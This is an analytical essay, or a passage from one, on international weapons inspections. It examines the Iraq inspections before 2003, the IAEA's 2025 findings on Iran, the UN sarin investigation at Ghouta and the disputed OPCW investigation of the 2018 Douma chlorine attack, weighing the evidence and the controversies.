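One explanation is that the Council had given Iraq the burden of proof. Blix accepted this and told PBS that it was not for his staff "to run around in every house in Iraq". The arrangement makes sense when the accused holds the evidence, as South Africa did when it opened its abandoned nuclear programme to the IAEA. But Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, partly to conceal that it had ever had them, and some of the proof was gone. Iraq said, for example, that it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs, a type built to carry biological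 agents. Excavations by UNSCOM and UNMOVIC accounted for 128, which left 29. Even a perfect count would not have shown how many Iraq had made. Blix's experts also doubted that anyone could measure how much anthrax had been poured into the ground more than a decade before.

Iraq may never have been able to fully meet the demand it faced. That alone can't explain the war, because France, Germany and Russia had voted for or accepted the same demand and still wanted inspections to continue. The Iraq Inquiry found that most Council members were not persuaded that inspections had achieved all they could.

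Another explanation is that governments read the "unresolved issues" as a list of hidden weapons. Blix objected to this repeatedly, and as the war began he said that having something unaccounted for "is not the same thing as saying it does exist", according to The Independent's *US was 'dubious' from the start, says disappointed Blix*. His own January report had made the misreading easier, because listeners who heard about 6,500 missing bombs were likely to picture bombs rather than a discrepancy between two sets of records. He corrected that impression publicly and privately in February, but it made no difference. When he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that Iraq might not have much after all, and that it would be absurd for 250,000 men to invade and find very little, Blair replied that the intelligence was clear, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

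The espionage scandal of the 1990s affected inspections mainly before 2003. UNSCOM had relied on experts and equipment lent by governments, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used its inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now had good grounds. The scandal helped end UNSCOM and gave Iraq a credible reason to keep out its successor, UNMOVIC. The resulting four-year gap in inspections later aroused suspicion. UNMOVIC's staff worked only for the UN, but Iraq still complained in January 2003 that inspectors were asking intelligence questions, a charge Blix called far-fetched. By then Iraq was admitting inspectors almost everywhere, so the scandal did little to limit what they could find. There is also little sign that it led Washington or London to doubt the inspectors' honesty.

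The military timetable is much better documented. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), British officials believed after Iraq's declaration of December 2002 that President Bush had decided to take military action early in 2003 unless Saddam was disarmed or gone. At the end of January, before either Blix or ElBaradei had delivered the second of these updates, Blair accepted a mid-March date for military action. The inquiry concluded that the timing was "entirely driven by the US Administration" and that war was not yet a last resort. The inspectors were asking for months more, but the governments planned to act within weeks. On 20 February, Britain's foreign intelligence service told Downing Street that it had asked its best sources to do everything possible to secure a "major find in the next two weeks".

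That timetable might have changed if officials had been open to being wrong. The Iraq Inquiry described an "ingrained belief" among British policymakers and intelligence officers that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities and could conceal its activities from inspectors. Anyone sure enough of Iraq's ability to hide things could explain away an empty site as successful concealment. As with the dirty-bomb inspections in Ukraine, an inspection that found nothing should have reduced suspicion at least a little, and dozens should have reduced it a good deal. The head of the intelligence service, Sir Richard Dearlove, instead wrote on 17 February that Iraq had the resources to thwart inspections, and that they might never produce conclusive physical evidence. He was right about that possibility, but he did not treat the lack of evidence as a reason to re-examine the intelligence.

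According to an argument published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), inspectors could have visited every suspected site within a few more months, and an invasion would have been harder to launch after they had found nothing. This is persuasive for the nuclear allegations, which ElBaradei had nearly finished investigating, but less so for the chemical and biological ones. UNMOVIC acknowledged in its May 2003 report that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the list of unresolved issues. With more time, inspectors would have finished searching the suspected sites without accounting for the missing quantities, and a government that wanted to invade could have kept citing those quantities.

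### Iran and the Board's resolution of June 2025

The IAEA's findings on Iran were more damaging. In a report of 31 May 2025, requested by its Board, the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. A companion report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 408.6 kilograms. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, and weapons typically need about 90%. By the agency's measure, roughly 42 kilograms at 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine. The agency also said it had no credible indications of an ongoing secret programme of the earlier kind.

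On 12 June the Board adopted a resolution declaring Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, the first such finding in almost twenty years. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, and eleven abstained. The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain the nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, and did not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

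Israel attacked the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. The number matched the IAEA's inventory. The claim of urgency depended on the alleged steps towards a weapon, and the evidence for those was Israeli intelligence that the inspectors had not confirmed. On 17 June Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". Five days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

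Iran's foreign ministry told Grossi that he had spoken too late. It accused him of obscuring the truth in a biased report that Western governments used to obtain the resolution and Israel then used as a pretext for its attack. Grossi replied that the report contained little new information and could hardly be a basis for military action, which was a political decision and not the agency's.

Iran's complaint about emphasis had some merit. The May report did include the sentence about the lack of credible indications, but among pages of serious violations, and Grossi made the point far more plainly once the bombing had started. If he had said it as plainly on 12 June, Israel would have found it somewhat harder to present the attack as a response to the inspectors' findings. It is much less likely that he could have stopped the attack. Netanyahu said on the day it began that he had ordered preparations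 in November 2024, more than six months before the resolution. The agency also could not have kept quiet about undeclared material to deny Israel an argument, since reporting such material is the purpose of safeguards.

In 2003 the American and British governments had to dispute or sidestep the inspectors' results. In 2025 Israel could cite the stockpile and the breach, while Iran could cite the lack of proof and blame the agency for everything else. In both cases, the accusing governments treated a failure to comply as an imminent threat. Inspectors could establish that Iraq's records did not add up, or that Iran had not explained traces of uranium, but judging whether the danger was urgent enough for war was outside their mandates. The Security Council could have considered that question, but the United States and Britain gave up seeking its approval in March 2003, and Israel did not ask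 for it.

The attack on Iran caused inspectors to lose much of their knowledge of its nuclear programme. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, the law took effect on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left two days later. A few returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. At the end of September, however, the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran said that the Cairo agreement no longer held. Iran formally ended the agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board had passed another resolution demanding information and access.

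By November 2025, inspectors had returned to several facilities that the bombing had not touched, but not to Fordow, Natanz or the damaged parts of Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day Israel attacked, but it could not verify where that uranium was or how much remained. In Iraq, the invading powers occupied the country and learned that the weapons were not there by searching it themselves. The governments that bombed Iran did not occupy it, so a new claim that Iran was secretly making a bomb would have been harder to check than the one made in June.

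## The 2013 sarin attack in Ghouta and the Secretary-General's Mechanism

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus, and people died in the streets and in their homes without visible wounds. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. An attack had clearly happened, whereas inspectors in Iraq and Iran were looking for weapons that might not exist. A UN team was already in Damascus, at the Syrian government's invitation, to investigate other attacks. Within four weeks it had confirmed that the rockets carried sarin, a nerve agent, but its mandate did not allow it to name who had fired them.

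### An investigation that needs an invitation

The team worked under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which is based on General Assembly resolution 42/37 C of November 1987. Security Council resolution 620 of August 1988 encourages the Secretary-General to investigate promptly, according to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General's Mechanism*. Neither resolution requires the accused state to admit investigators, so the Secretary-General's team needs that state's consent to enter.

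Since 1997 the OPCW has investigated chemical attacks in its own member states, so the Mechanism covers countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Syria was in 2013. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General’s Mechanism* lists only two earlier investigations under the current guidelines, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992.

According to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the Mechanism's roster lists experts, laboratories, and consultants who advise on planning and reporting. For Syria, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the OPCW for a team of experts and WHO for medical support, and chose the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead them. The samples went to OPCW-designated laboratories in Finland, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

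### Five months of bargaining

On 19 March 2013 the Syrian government told the UN that "armed terrorist groups" had fired a rocket at Khan al-Assal, a village near Aleppo, and that the fumes had killed 25 people. The government itself requested an impartial mission the next day, and Ban set one up the day after that. The mission's final report, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), records that Britain and France also asked Ban to investigate Khan al-Assal, as well as alleged attacks at Homs and at Otaybah, near Damascus, and that in June the United States accused the Syrian government of carrying out the Khan al-Assal attack.

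Syria wanted the mission to investigate only Khan al-Assal, while the UN insisted that Ban had to consider every credible allegation from any member state. An advance team waited in Cyprus from 7 April to 12 May. In Turkey, the mission interviewed witnesses and watched an autopsy on a woman from the Syrian town of Saraqueb, whose organs showed signs of sarin. Sellström and the UN's disarmament chief reached an agreement with Syria in Damascus in late July, and the two sides settled the details in letters of 13 and 14 August. The team arrived on 18 August with 14 days to investigate three sites.

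Ban was right to insist on a broader mission, because one confined to Khan al-Assal would have checked only the accusation Syria had chosen to make. But the delay hurt the investigation there. The team never reached the village, and judged that samples taken there six months after the attack would have had negligible value as evidence. The team was in Damascus by luck when Ghouta was attacked on 21 August.

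Dozens of governments asked Ban to investigate Ghouta, but the inspectors could not visit until Syria agreed on 25 August and the UN made separate arrangements with the rebels. These arrangements produced a five-hour daily ceasefire. On 26 August, five days after the attack, an unidentified sniper fired on the inspectors' convoy. They continued and spent two hours in Moadamiyah, in western Ghouta. On 28 and 29 August they spent another five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, in the east.

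### The samples, patients and rockets

The September report from the United Nations (2013) includes the individual laboratory results, which differ between the two areas:

| | Moadamiyah | Zamalka and Ein Tarma |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | 13 | 17 |
| Samples with intact sarin, first laboratory | 0 | 10 |
| Samples with intact sarin, second laboratory | 0 | 17 |
| Blood samples showing sarin exposure, by laboratory | 14 and 15 of 15 | 15 and 16 of 19 |
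| Urine samples showing sarin exposure | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Rocket diameter | 140 mm | 330 mm |
| Direction of flight | 215° | 105° |

Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples, and two others analysed the blood. Three hair samples tested negative. In Moadamiyah at least one laboratory found a breakdown product or by-product of sarin in five of the 13 environmental samples, but neither found sarin itself. Sarin's quick disappearance cannot fully explain this, because the inspectors sampled the eastern suburbs later and found plenty of sarin there. Many of the Moadamiyah samples were wipes from apartment floors or pieces of bedding, whereas in the east the team had rocket parts and soil from beside a warhead. The mission's statement that sarin rockets struck all three places is therefore very well supported in the east, but in Moadamiyah it depends more on evidence from the patients.

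The patients are strong evidence because the high rate of positive tests among them shows that they had been exposed to sarin. Local doctors used the mission's checklist to select 80 survivors, and the mission's medical experts examined 36 of them. Of these, 78% reported losing consciousness and 61% shortness of breath. Days after the attack, 39% were still confused and 14% still had constricted pupils, a typical effect of nerve agents. Because the mission had asked for severe cases, the rate of positive tests can't be used to estimate what share of Ghouta's residents inhaled sarin.

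More than 50 survivors and health workers described shelling followed by the same symptoms. Two brothers in Zamalka said they were the only survivors of 40 relatives in one building. Falling temperatures between two and five in the morning kept the heavy gas near the ground and let it sink into the lower floors where people were sheltering.

The inspectors also reported weaknesses in their evidence. A local opposition leader took "custody" of the mission, arranged its movements and controlled the crowds. Other people had walked over the sites and moved fragments, and in the east some arrived carrying more suspected munitions, which the inspectors thought might suggest tampering. A rebel group could have moved fragments, but it would have found it much harder to produce blood samples containing sarin from more than 25 people without poisoning them.

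The mission concluded that it had "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying sarin had been used. This standard is stricter than the "reasonable grounds" that the OPCW later used for Douma, but less strict than a criminal court's. In December the mission reported that further laboratory results confirmed its findings.

### How readers worked out who fired

Sellström could not name a culprit, but Western officials said the technical details clearly implicated President Bashar al-Assad's forces, as The Moscow Times (2013) reported. They could say so because the inspectors had recorded details that bear on who could have launched a rocket. To establish that it had delivered sarin, they noted its type, its capacity and the angle at which it had landed.

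The larger rocket the mission examined had a drum-shaped warhead that could hold 56 litres of liquid, plus or minus six. Human Rights Watch judged that this type was probably made in Syria and identified the smaller one as a Soviet-era design. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that the rockets were professionally manufactured and that there was no evidence that rebels had sarin, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013).

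The rockets' measured directions of flight attracted the most attention. At Ein Tarma a rocket motor had stuck in soft earth, pointing back the way it had come on a bearing of 285°, so it had been flying towards 105°, roughly east-south-east. In Moadamiyah the inspectors drew a line from a crater to the hole the rocket had torn in a screen of plants. The line pointed back along a bearing of 35°, so the rocket had been flying towards 215°. The inspectors judged the other three impact sites unsuitable for measuring direction this way.

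Anyone with a map could extend the two lines backwards to where they cross, at Mount Qasioun, a heavily fortified government position overlooking Damascus. Mother Jones' *Yep, the Ghouta Gas Attacks Were Carried Out By the Assad Regime* includes a map showing this. Human Rights Watch drew the same lines and pointed to a Republican Guard base about 9.5 kilometres from the impact sites.

The crossing point was weaker evidence of a launch site than many people believed. A bearing gives a direction but no distance, and any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, so the crossing matters only if both rockets came from the same place. At nine and a half kilometres, an error of five degrees would move the supposed launch site by more than 800 metres. The Moadamiyah rocket had also struck the corner of another building before it reached the plants, according to the inspectors' reconstruction,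 and that collision could have turned it.

### The dispute over rocket range

In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the distance the rockets were said to have flown. They used the larger rocket's dimensions and likely fuel to calculate a range of about two kilometres. Its blunt warhead was about 36 centimetres wide and the motor behind it 12 centimetres wide, so air resistance would have slowed it quickly. At that range, it could not have come from Mount Qasioun, or from the parts of government-held Damascus marked on a map that the White House had published while arguing for airstrikes.

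Lloyd and Postol were probably right about the range. Sellström had said in December that two kilometres was a fair guess. Their calculation invalidates the eastern half of the argument from crossing lines and is a serious criticism of how the United States presented its intelligence. It does not apply to the smaller rocket in Moadamiyah, because a standard rocket of that type can fly nearly ten kilometres.

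A short range places the launcher within about two kilometres of the impact sites, roughly to the west-north-west, where the front line ran. That alone does not shift the blame to the rebels. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who studied videos of the war, argued that government troops held ground close enough to fire from. Those who blame the rebels place the launcher on rebel ground. The UN mission examined only the places where rockets had landed, so no neutral inspector has settled the question.

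### The case that rebels did it

Assad's government and Russia said that rebels had gassed people in their own territory to bring the United States into the war. The American journalist Seymour Hersh brought this idea to a wider audience in December 2013, when he wrote that American intelligence knew of a jihadist group able to make sarin. The timing of the attack seemed to support the idea, because President Obama had called chemical attacks a red line and a government would be foolish to cross it with UN inspectors a short drive away. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, asked why no rebel fighters had died and said that "the rockets missed all their targets".

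Churkin's point has little support in the UN's findings. The mission did not report how many of the victims were fighters, and a heavy gas drifting into homes at night would kill mostly families wherever the fighters were. The argument from timing is better, but it assumes that Syrian commanders expected to be punished for the attack. They may have expected the inspectors to stay confined to their agreed sites, or some officers may have acted without thinking about the inspectors.

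Those who blame rebels for the Ghouta attack have better evidence in the mission's final report. Syria had alleged three chemical attacks on its soldiers in the days after 21 August. For one of them, in the Damascus district of Jobar, the government supplied four blood samples that tested positive for sarin, and DNA tests confirmed that they came from the soldiers it had named. One of four samples that the UN team took a month later was also positive. The mission called small-scale use of chemical weapons there "probable". It also found evidence suggesting a small attack at Ashrafiah Sahnaya, though the blood samples it took from soldiers there were negative. At Bahhariyeh, the third site, every sample was negative.

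The DNA tests show whose blood it was, but not where or how the soldiers had inhaled sarin. The mission could not connect them to the alleged site in Jobar, where government teams had already removed the remains of two explosive devices. Some rebels may therefore have had a little sarin in August 2013, but the attack on Ghouta needed far more. Ten of the larger warheads, if full, would hold about 560 litres. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and its own factory, yet made only tens of kilograms. The rebels would also have needed the rockets, and Higgins said that in 18 months of studying the war's weapons he had never seen the opposition use either type.

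The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which had a broader mandate, came closer to naming a culprit. The government was still keeping it out of the country, but it reported in early 2014 that the perpetrators had probably had access to the Syrian military's chemical stockpile.

Laboratory tests later supported this by comparing samples from the attacks with the declared stockpile that Syria handed over for destruction in 2014. In January 2018 Reuters reported that the tests had found chemical markers linking the stockpile to Ghouta, Khan al-Assal and the 2017 attack on Khan Sheikhoun, according to TRT World. If the report is accurate, it almost rules out homemade sarin. Rebels could still have stolen the agent, but they would have had to take hundreds of litres of it along with suitable rockets, and the Syrian government would have had strong reason to announce the theft.

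Khan al-Assal remains puzzling because the victims included government soldiers and the rocket landed near an army position. If the sarin came from the state's own stockpile, the army may have hit its own side by mistake, or someone may have stolen a small amount. Neither possibility does much to weaken the case on Ghouta, where the quantity of sarin, the rockets and the chemistry all make government responsibility by far the most likely explanation.

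### From the report to the courts

The UN published the report on 16 September. By then Washington had threatened airstrikes and agreed a disarmament plan with Moscow, and Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The threat and the deal therefore deserve more credit for Syria's decision than Sellström's findings do. On 27 September the Security Council adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The resolution's preamble acknowledged the mission's report (UN Security Council, *Syria*, 2013), so Russia voted for a text that noted the sarin findings while still disputing who was guilty. Any punishment for breaking the agreement would have needed another resolution, which Russia could veto.

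The OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria oversaw the destruction of the declared weapons until September 2014. Syria's declaration was incomplete. In June 2026 the new Syrian government began adding to it a production facility, two storage sites and munitions that its predecessor had hidden, according to UA.News' *Syria says 18 suspects detained over chemical attacks*. The OPCW restored Syria's full membership rights that July.

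Prosecuting anyone took far longer. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have given the court jurisdiction. Syrian survivors and campaigners turned instead to European courts. According to The Media Line's *New Syrian Chemical Weapons Find Could Help Prosecute Perpetrators of War Crimes*, the efforts in Germany and Sweden rely on universal jurisdiction, a principle under which both countries allow prosecutions for some grave crimes committed abroad. The Open Society Justice Initiative's public summary of one criminal complaint (2020) combines the UN mission's description of the weather with witness accounts of six strikes on eastern Ghouta between 1.20 and 2.39 a.m.

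French judges went furthest, issuing an arrest warrant for Assad over the attacks in November 2023. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was head of state when the judges signed it. Investigating judges then issued another. Assad had fled to Russia after his fall in December 2024, so a French trial would probably have to take place without him.

Trials in Syria have become a real prospect. On 13 October 2026 the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said that 18 suspects in chemical weapons cases, including senior officers, were in custody and appearing before a specialised court. He said Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 official documents and access to witnesses. Investigators have also found old munitions similar to those fired at Ghouta. A retired Syrian general told The Media Line that the munitions could help prosecutors if they match the earlier evidence.

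Syrian law is less ready for a chemical weapons trial than the evidence is. The criminal code has no explicit provisions on war crimes or crimes against humanity, as Syria Direct's *As Atef Najib’s trial proceeds, what legal basis exists for transitional justice?* (2026) explains. In the first trial of an official from Assad's government, over the repression of protests in 2011, the judge relied on the interim constitution and on treaties that Syria had signed but never written into its law. Defence lawyers in a chemical weapons case could challenge the same approach.

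*Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (Abdulghany, 2026) argues that prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. For Ghouta, the UN mission has established the date, the places, the agent and the rockets. Prosecutors still have to show who gave the order and who carried it out, and they will need the archives and the former officers to do so.

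## The Douma investigation and the dispute inside the OPCW

Two former OPCW inspectors who had helped with the Douma investigation became its best-known critics after their doubts leaked, whereas the people who disputed the UN's findings on Ghouta had taken no part in that inspection. The two inspectors questioned whether the gas cylinders at the scene had fallen from the air, whether the traces of chlorine were significant, and whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. They also said that someone had rewritten the team's interim report. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), the Syrian government's defenders claimed that the OPCW had manipulated its evidence to help justify Western airstrikes.

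### From the attack to the third report

By April 2018, Douma was the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta. Talks about its surrender broke down on 6 April, and heavy bombing resumed. The next evening, people reported gas at two apartment buildings. In one, which investigators call Location 2, residents were sheltering from the bombs, and a yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof terrace above them. The other, Location 4, was empty, and a second cylinder lay on a bed there. Jaysh al-Islam, the rebel group that held the town, negotiated its surrender the following morning.

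Russian officers visited Location 2 on 9 April, and American, British and French aircraft and missiles struck Syrian targets on 14 April. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) reached Location 2 on 21 April and Location 4 on 25 April, when Russian military police were guarding the sites. The earlier strikes made the inspectors' task politically harder, because a finding that no attack had taken place would have embarrassed three governments that help to fund the OPCW. This also made people readier to believe later complaints that the team had been pressured.

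The FFM issued an interim report on 6 July 2018, according to the OPCW's *Douma* timeline. It was then still studying the significance of the chlorinated chemicals in its samples. In its final report of March 2019, the FFM called chlorine the "likely" weapon but described the two cylinders only as a "possible" source.

The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), whose job was to name the attacker, took up the case in January 2021. Its report, which the OPCW (2023) issued two years later, draws on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40, and that chlorine had killed 43 named people at Location 2. Syria had refused to let the team visit either building.

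Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western support. The IIT divided this into claims it could test: that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, doused the rooms with bleach or pesticide, brought in bodies from elsewhere, or filmed people pretending to be ill.

### The two cylinders

In May 2019 a website run by academics critical of Western accounts of the war published an "Engineering Assessment" of the cylinders. Its author was Ian Henderson, a veteran inspector whom the OPCW calls Inspector A. He dated it two days before the FFM's final report, which did not mention it. He saw a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" rather than dropped from an aircraft.

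Henderson calculated that a falling cylinder should have gone right through the concrete at Location 2. The actual cylinder had made a hole and stopped, so he concluded that someone had most likely laid it in an existing crater. At Location 4, he could not work out how the cylinder had passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact, or how it had then moved sideways onto the bed.

The IIT's experts replied that Henderson had assumed a drop of at least 500 metres without justifying that figure. The height matters because, if one ignores air resistance, an object that falls from height h lands at a speed of

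v = √(2gh),

where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. This gives 99 metres per second from 500 metres, but only 59 from 175 metres. An impact at about 55 metres per second would have made the hole at Location 2, according to the IIT's ballistics expert, and the team's simulations, which allowed for air resistance, matched that speed to a drop of about 175 metres. Henderson's calculation is therefore good evidence that the cylinder did not fall freely from 500 metres. It is not evidence that the cylinder was never dropped.

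Russia objected that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, because rebels might shoot them down. The IIT answered that the attack took place after sunset and that the helicopters could fly that low. This makes a low flight possible, but doesn't fully explain why a crew would have risked it. The flight records are more persuasive. Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04, then at least five during the half hour of the attack. Their take-off times from Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, were consistent with the time needed to reach Douma.

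At Location 4, the cylinder and its metal cradle were originally about 167.5 centimetres long, and the hole in the roof was 166. The IIT estimated that the impact had bent the fins and shortened the assembly to about 150 centimetres, so it could have passed through. The experts called it plausible that the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, hit the floor, bounced and turned over, which would explain how it ended up on the bed. This is only a reconstruction, but Henderson's failure to find such a path does not mean that none exists.

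The trajectory simulations are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In one pair of simulations, a cylinder that left the helicopter at an angle of 101 degrees landed flat, as at Location 4, while one that left at 105 degrees landed nose-first, as at Location 2. One helicopter could have caused both kinds of damage on a single flight. But a model this sensitive to small changes in angle can fit many outcomes, so the match with these two shows mainly that an air drop was possible.

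The tests of other explanations are more informative. Specialists dropped replica cylinders onto a replica roof from 16 metres, slightly more than the tallest neighbouring building rises above Location 4, and the cylinders did not break through. Rebels had improvised mortars, known as hell cannons, that could fire objects of up to 800 kilograms, but the cylinders' fixed fins would have prevented the tight fit such a barrel needs. The experts also found no sign that an explosive had made either hole.

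That leaves the possibility that people carried the cylinders upstairs. The IIT considered this highly unlikely because each assembly weighed nearly 300 kilograms and would have had to go through narrow corridors during heavy shelling. An empty cylinder would have weighed much less, so this argument does not rule out a scene staged with empty cylinders. But a video from Location 2, taken an hour after the attack, shows frost on the cylinder. Liquefied gas cools its container sharply as it escapes, so the frost suggests that the cylinder had just released a large amount of gas. The valve had also broken off rather than been unscrewed.

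The OPCW answered Henderson's engineering objections on the evidence more than three and a half years after the leak. The FFM had consulted three outside experts in late 2018, but their full reports remained unpublished. Readers in 2019 could therefore examine Henderson's reasoning but not the reasoning the FFM had preferred to it.

### The traces of chlorine

The other dissenter, Inspector B, spoke to journalists under the name "Alex". In a June 2018 email that WikiLeaks later published, he objected to a draft that referred to "high levels" of chlorinated organic chemicals. He wrote that most were present only in parts per billion, some at just one or two. Bleach can produce some of the same compounds, so he thought it misleading to single out chlorine gas. The final report cited "the levels" of these compounds as evidence but did not give the concentrations.

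Chlorine gas disappears within hours. What inspectors find weeks later depends on how much suitable material the gas reacted with and how much of the product has survived, so a tiny concentration does not by itself mean that there was little gas. It is more useful to ask which compounds formed, and where.

The IIT concentrated on phenols, organic chemicals that can take up chlorine atoms one at a time. Each added atom makes the next harder to attach. Bleach and chlorine gas can both add three, producing trichlorophenol, the compound the FFM had found. According to the IIT's chemist, adding a fourth to make tetrachlorophenol requires concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the hole at Location 2, and in a pillow cover and paint chips at Location 4. Concrete from the street outside Location 2 contained only phenols with fewer chlorine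 atoms, and a control sample from 20 metres along the street contained no reportable amount.

Some wood preservatives also contain tetrachlorophenol, but as a minor ingredient alongside pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories did not find in any of these samples.

One laboratory also exposed pieces of the wood the FFM had collected to concentrated chlorine. Trichlorophenol increased about fivefold in some pieces and a hundredfold in others. A small increase suggests that earlier exposure had used up much of the material that could react. The most heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, both in the room under the cylinder and in the basement, where chlorine would collect because it is 2.5 times as dense as air. This test is a good response to the complaint about trace amounts because it estimates past exposure without relying on how much residue was left.

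The chemical case has two weaknesses. First, the concrete from Location 2 that contained tetrachlorophenol came from a third party, who had collected it on 8 April, and an OPCW-designated laboratory did not receive it until 24 July. The IIT had to reconstruct its chain of custody. The FFM collected the Location 4 samples itself, so they do not have this problem. Second, the claim that bleach cannot add the fourth chlorine atom depends on the absence of any published report that it can. Treating similar concrete with bleach would have been a more direct test.

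The case against bleach is strong. Conifer wood from both buildings contained trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, and chlorine gas is the only single chemical that would produce both. Someone imitating this with bleach would have needed a second chemical and several rounds of treatment and rinsing, and would have had to guess which pieces of wood the inspectors would take. Scientists did not generally know about this pair of markers in 2018. Russia had also partly moved away from the bleach theory. In a paper sent to the UN in May 2019, it said it did not contest the finding that the cylinders "may have contained molecular chlorine".

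Chemical analysis alone can't show who was responsible, because a full cylinder that someone carried upstairs and opened would leave the same residues as one dropped from a helicopter. Assigning blame depends on the ballistic evidence and the flight records.

### The victims' symptoms

In June 2018 investigators met a group of toxicologists. According to leaked notes, the toxicologists saw no correlation between the victims' symptoms and exposure to chlorine. They thought the heavy foaming at the mouth had appeared too soon after the attack. They also doubted that people would have collapsed in the middle of rooms when cleaner air was a short distance away. Among other possibilities, they suggested that the scene might have been propaganda.

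The FFM's final report did not describe this advice. It said that, without autopsies or samples from the dead, the team could not link the symptoms precisely to a specific chemical. Readers could not tell from this cautious statement that experts had told members of the team something much more damaging.

The IIT gave a new toxicologist anonymous accounts from 55 people and obtained two independently built models of how the gas would have spread. At 25 to 50 parts per million of chlorine, fluid takes three to four hours to build up in the lungs, but above 400 parts per million, people die within minutes. The team estimated the concentration at Location 2 to be at least 1,000 parts per million. In the models, people on the third floor had about 20 seconds to escape and those on the second floor about a minute, because the gas quickly filled the only staircase.

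These results address both doubts the earlier toxicologists raised. The foam could have appeared quickly if the dose was very high, and people could have died indoors because their way out was full of gas. Some residents also climbed towards the source. People in eastern Ghouta had learned to go upstairs to escape gas released at street level, but doing so is fatal when the gas comes from the roof.

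The models assume a release from the rooftop cylinder, so they can show only that such a release would explain the deaths. The IIT acknowledged that none of the symptoms was exclusive to chlorine. It listed constricted pupils among the signs it saw but gave no specific mechanism for them in its discussion of symptoms. Constricted pupils are more typical of nerve agents, which the laboratories had looked for and not found.

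The team also considered whether rebels had moved bodies into the building. Witnesses and medical staff reported no wounds from blows or shrapnel, and the IIT saw none in verified images, which counts against the idea that ordinary shelling killed the victims. The stiffness of the bodies is less helpful, because it indicated only that the victims had died no more than about nine to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out in the early hours of 8 April. With the 16-hour limit, a person whose body was removed at 4 a.m. could have died as early as noon on 7 April, several hours before the reported attack.

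The OPCW therefore answered the medical objection on medical grounds, but the answer was incomplete because it did not explain why the published account left out the toxicologists' advice from June 2018.

### The interim report and the inquiry into the leaks

Inspector B's other complaint was that a revised version of the interim report distorted the team's work. The team's draft said there was not enough evidence to conclude that chlorine had come from the cylinders, while the revised version said there was enough evidence to call this likely. After he protested, the OPCW published an interim report in July 2018 that made neither claim but left out much of the team's draft discussion of the symptoms and the cylinders.

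WikiLeaks published one email on 23 November 2019 and five more documents on 14 December. Four of the six concerned the interim report, according to Al-Bab. In January 2020 Henderson addressed an informal meeting of Security Council members by video. According to a United Nations (2020) summary, he said the team had "serious misgivings" by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had happened. He added that he was not a whistleblower, that he held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the matter.

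The OPCW responded on 6 February 2020 with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, Melono (2020) said she had led the inquiry with help from two external investigators. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) draws on 29 interviews, but both former inspectors refused to cooperate.

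According to the inquiry, Henderson had not been a member of the FFM and had played a minor supporting role. His team leader had told him not to contact outsiders about the cylinders, but he enlisted university professors and gave them a USB drive containing highly classified files. Inspector B had never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training to go into the field. He had stopped working for the OPCW in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. The investigators concluded that both men had deliberately breached confidentiality, but they did not have enough evidence that either had given the assessment to the website.

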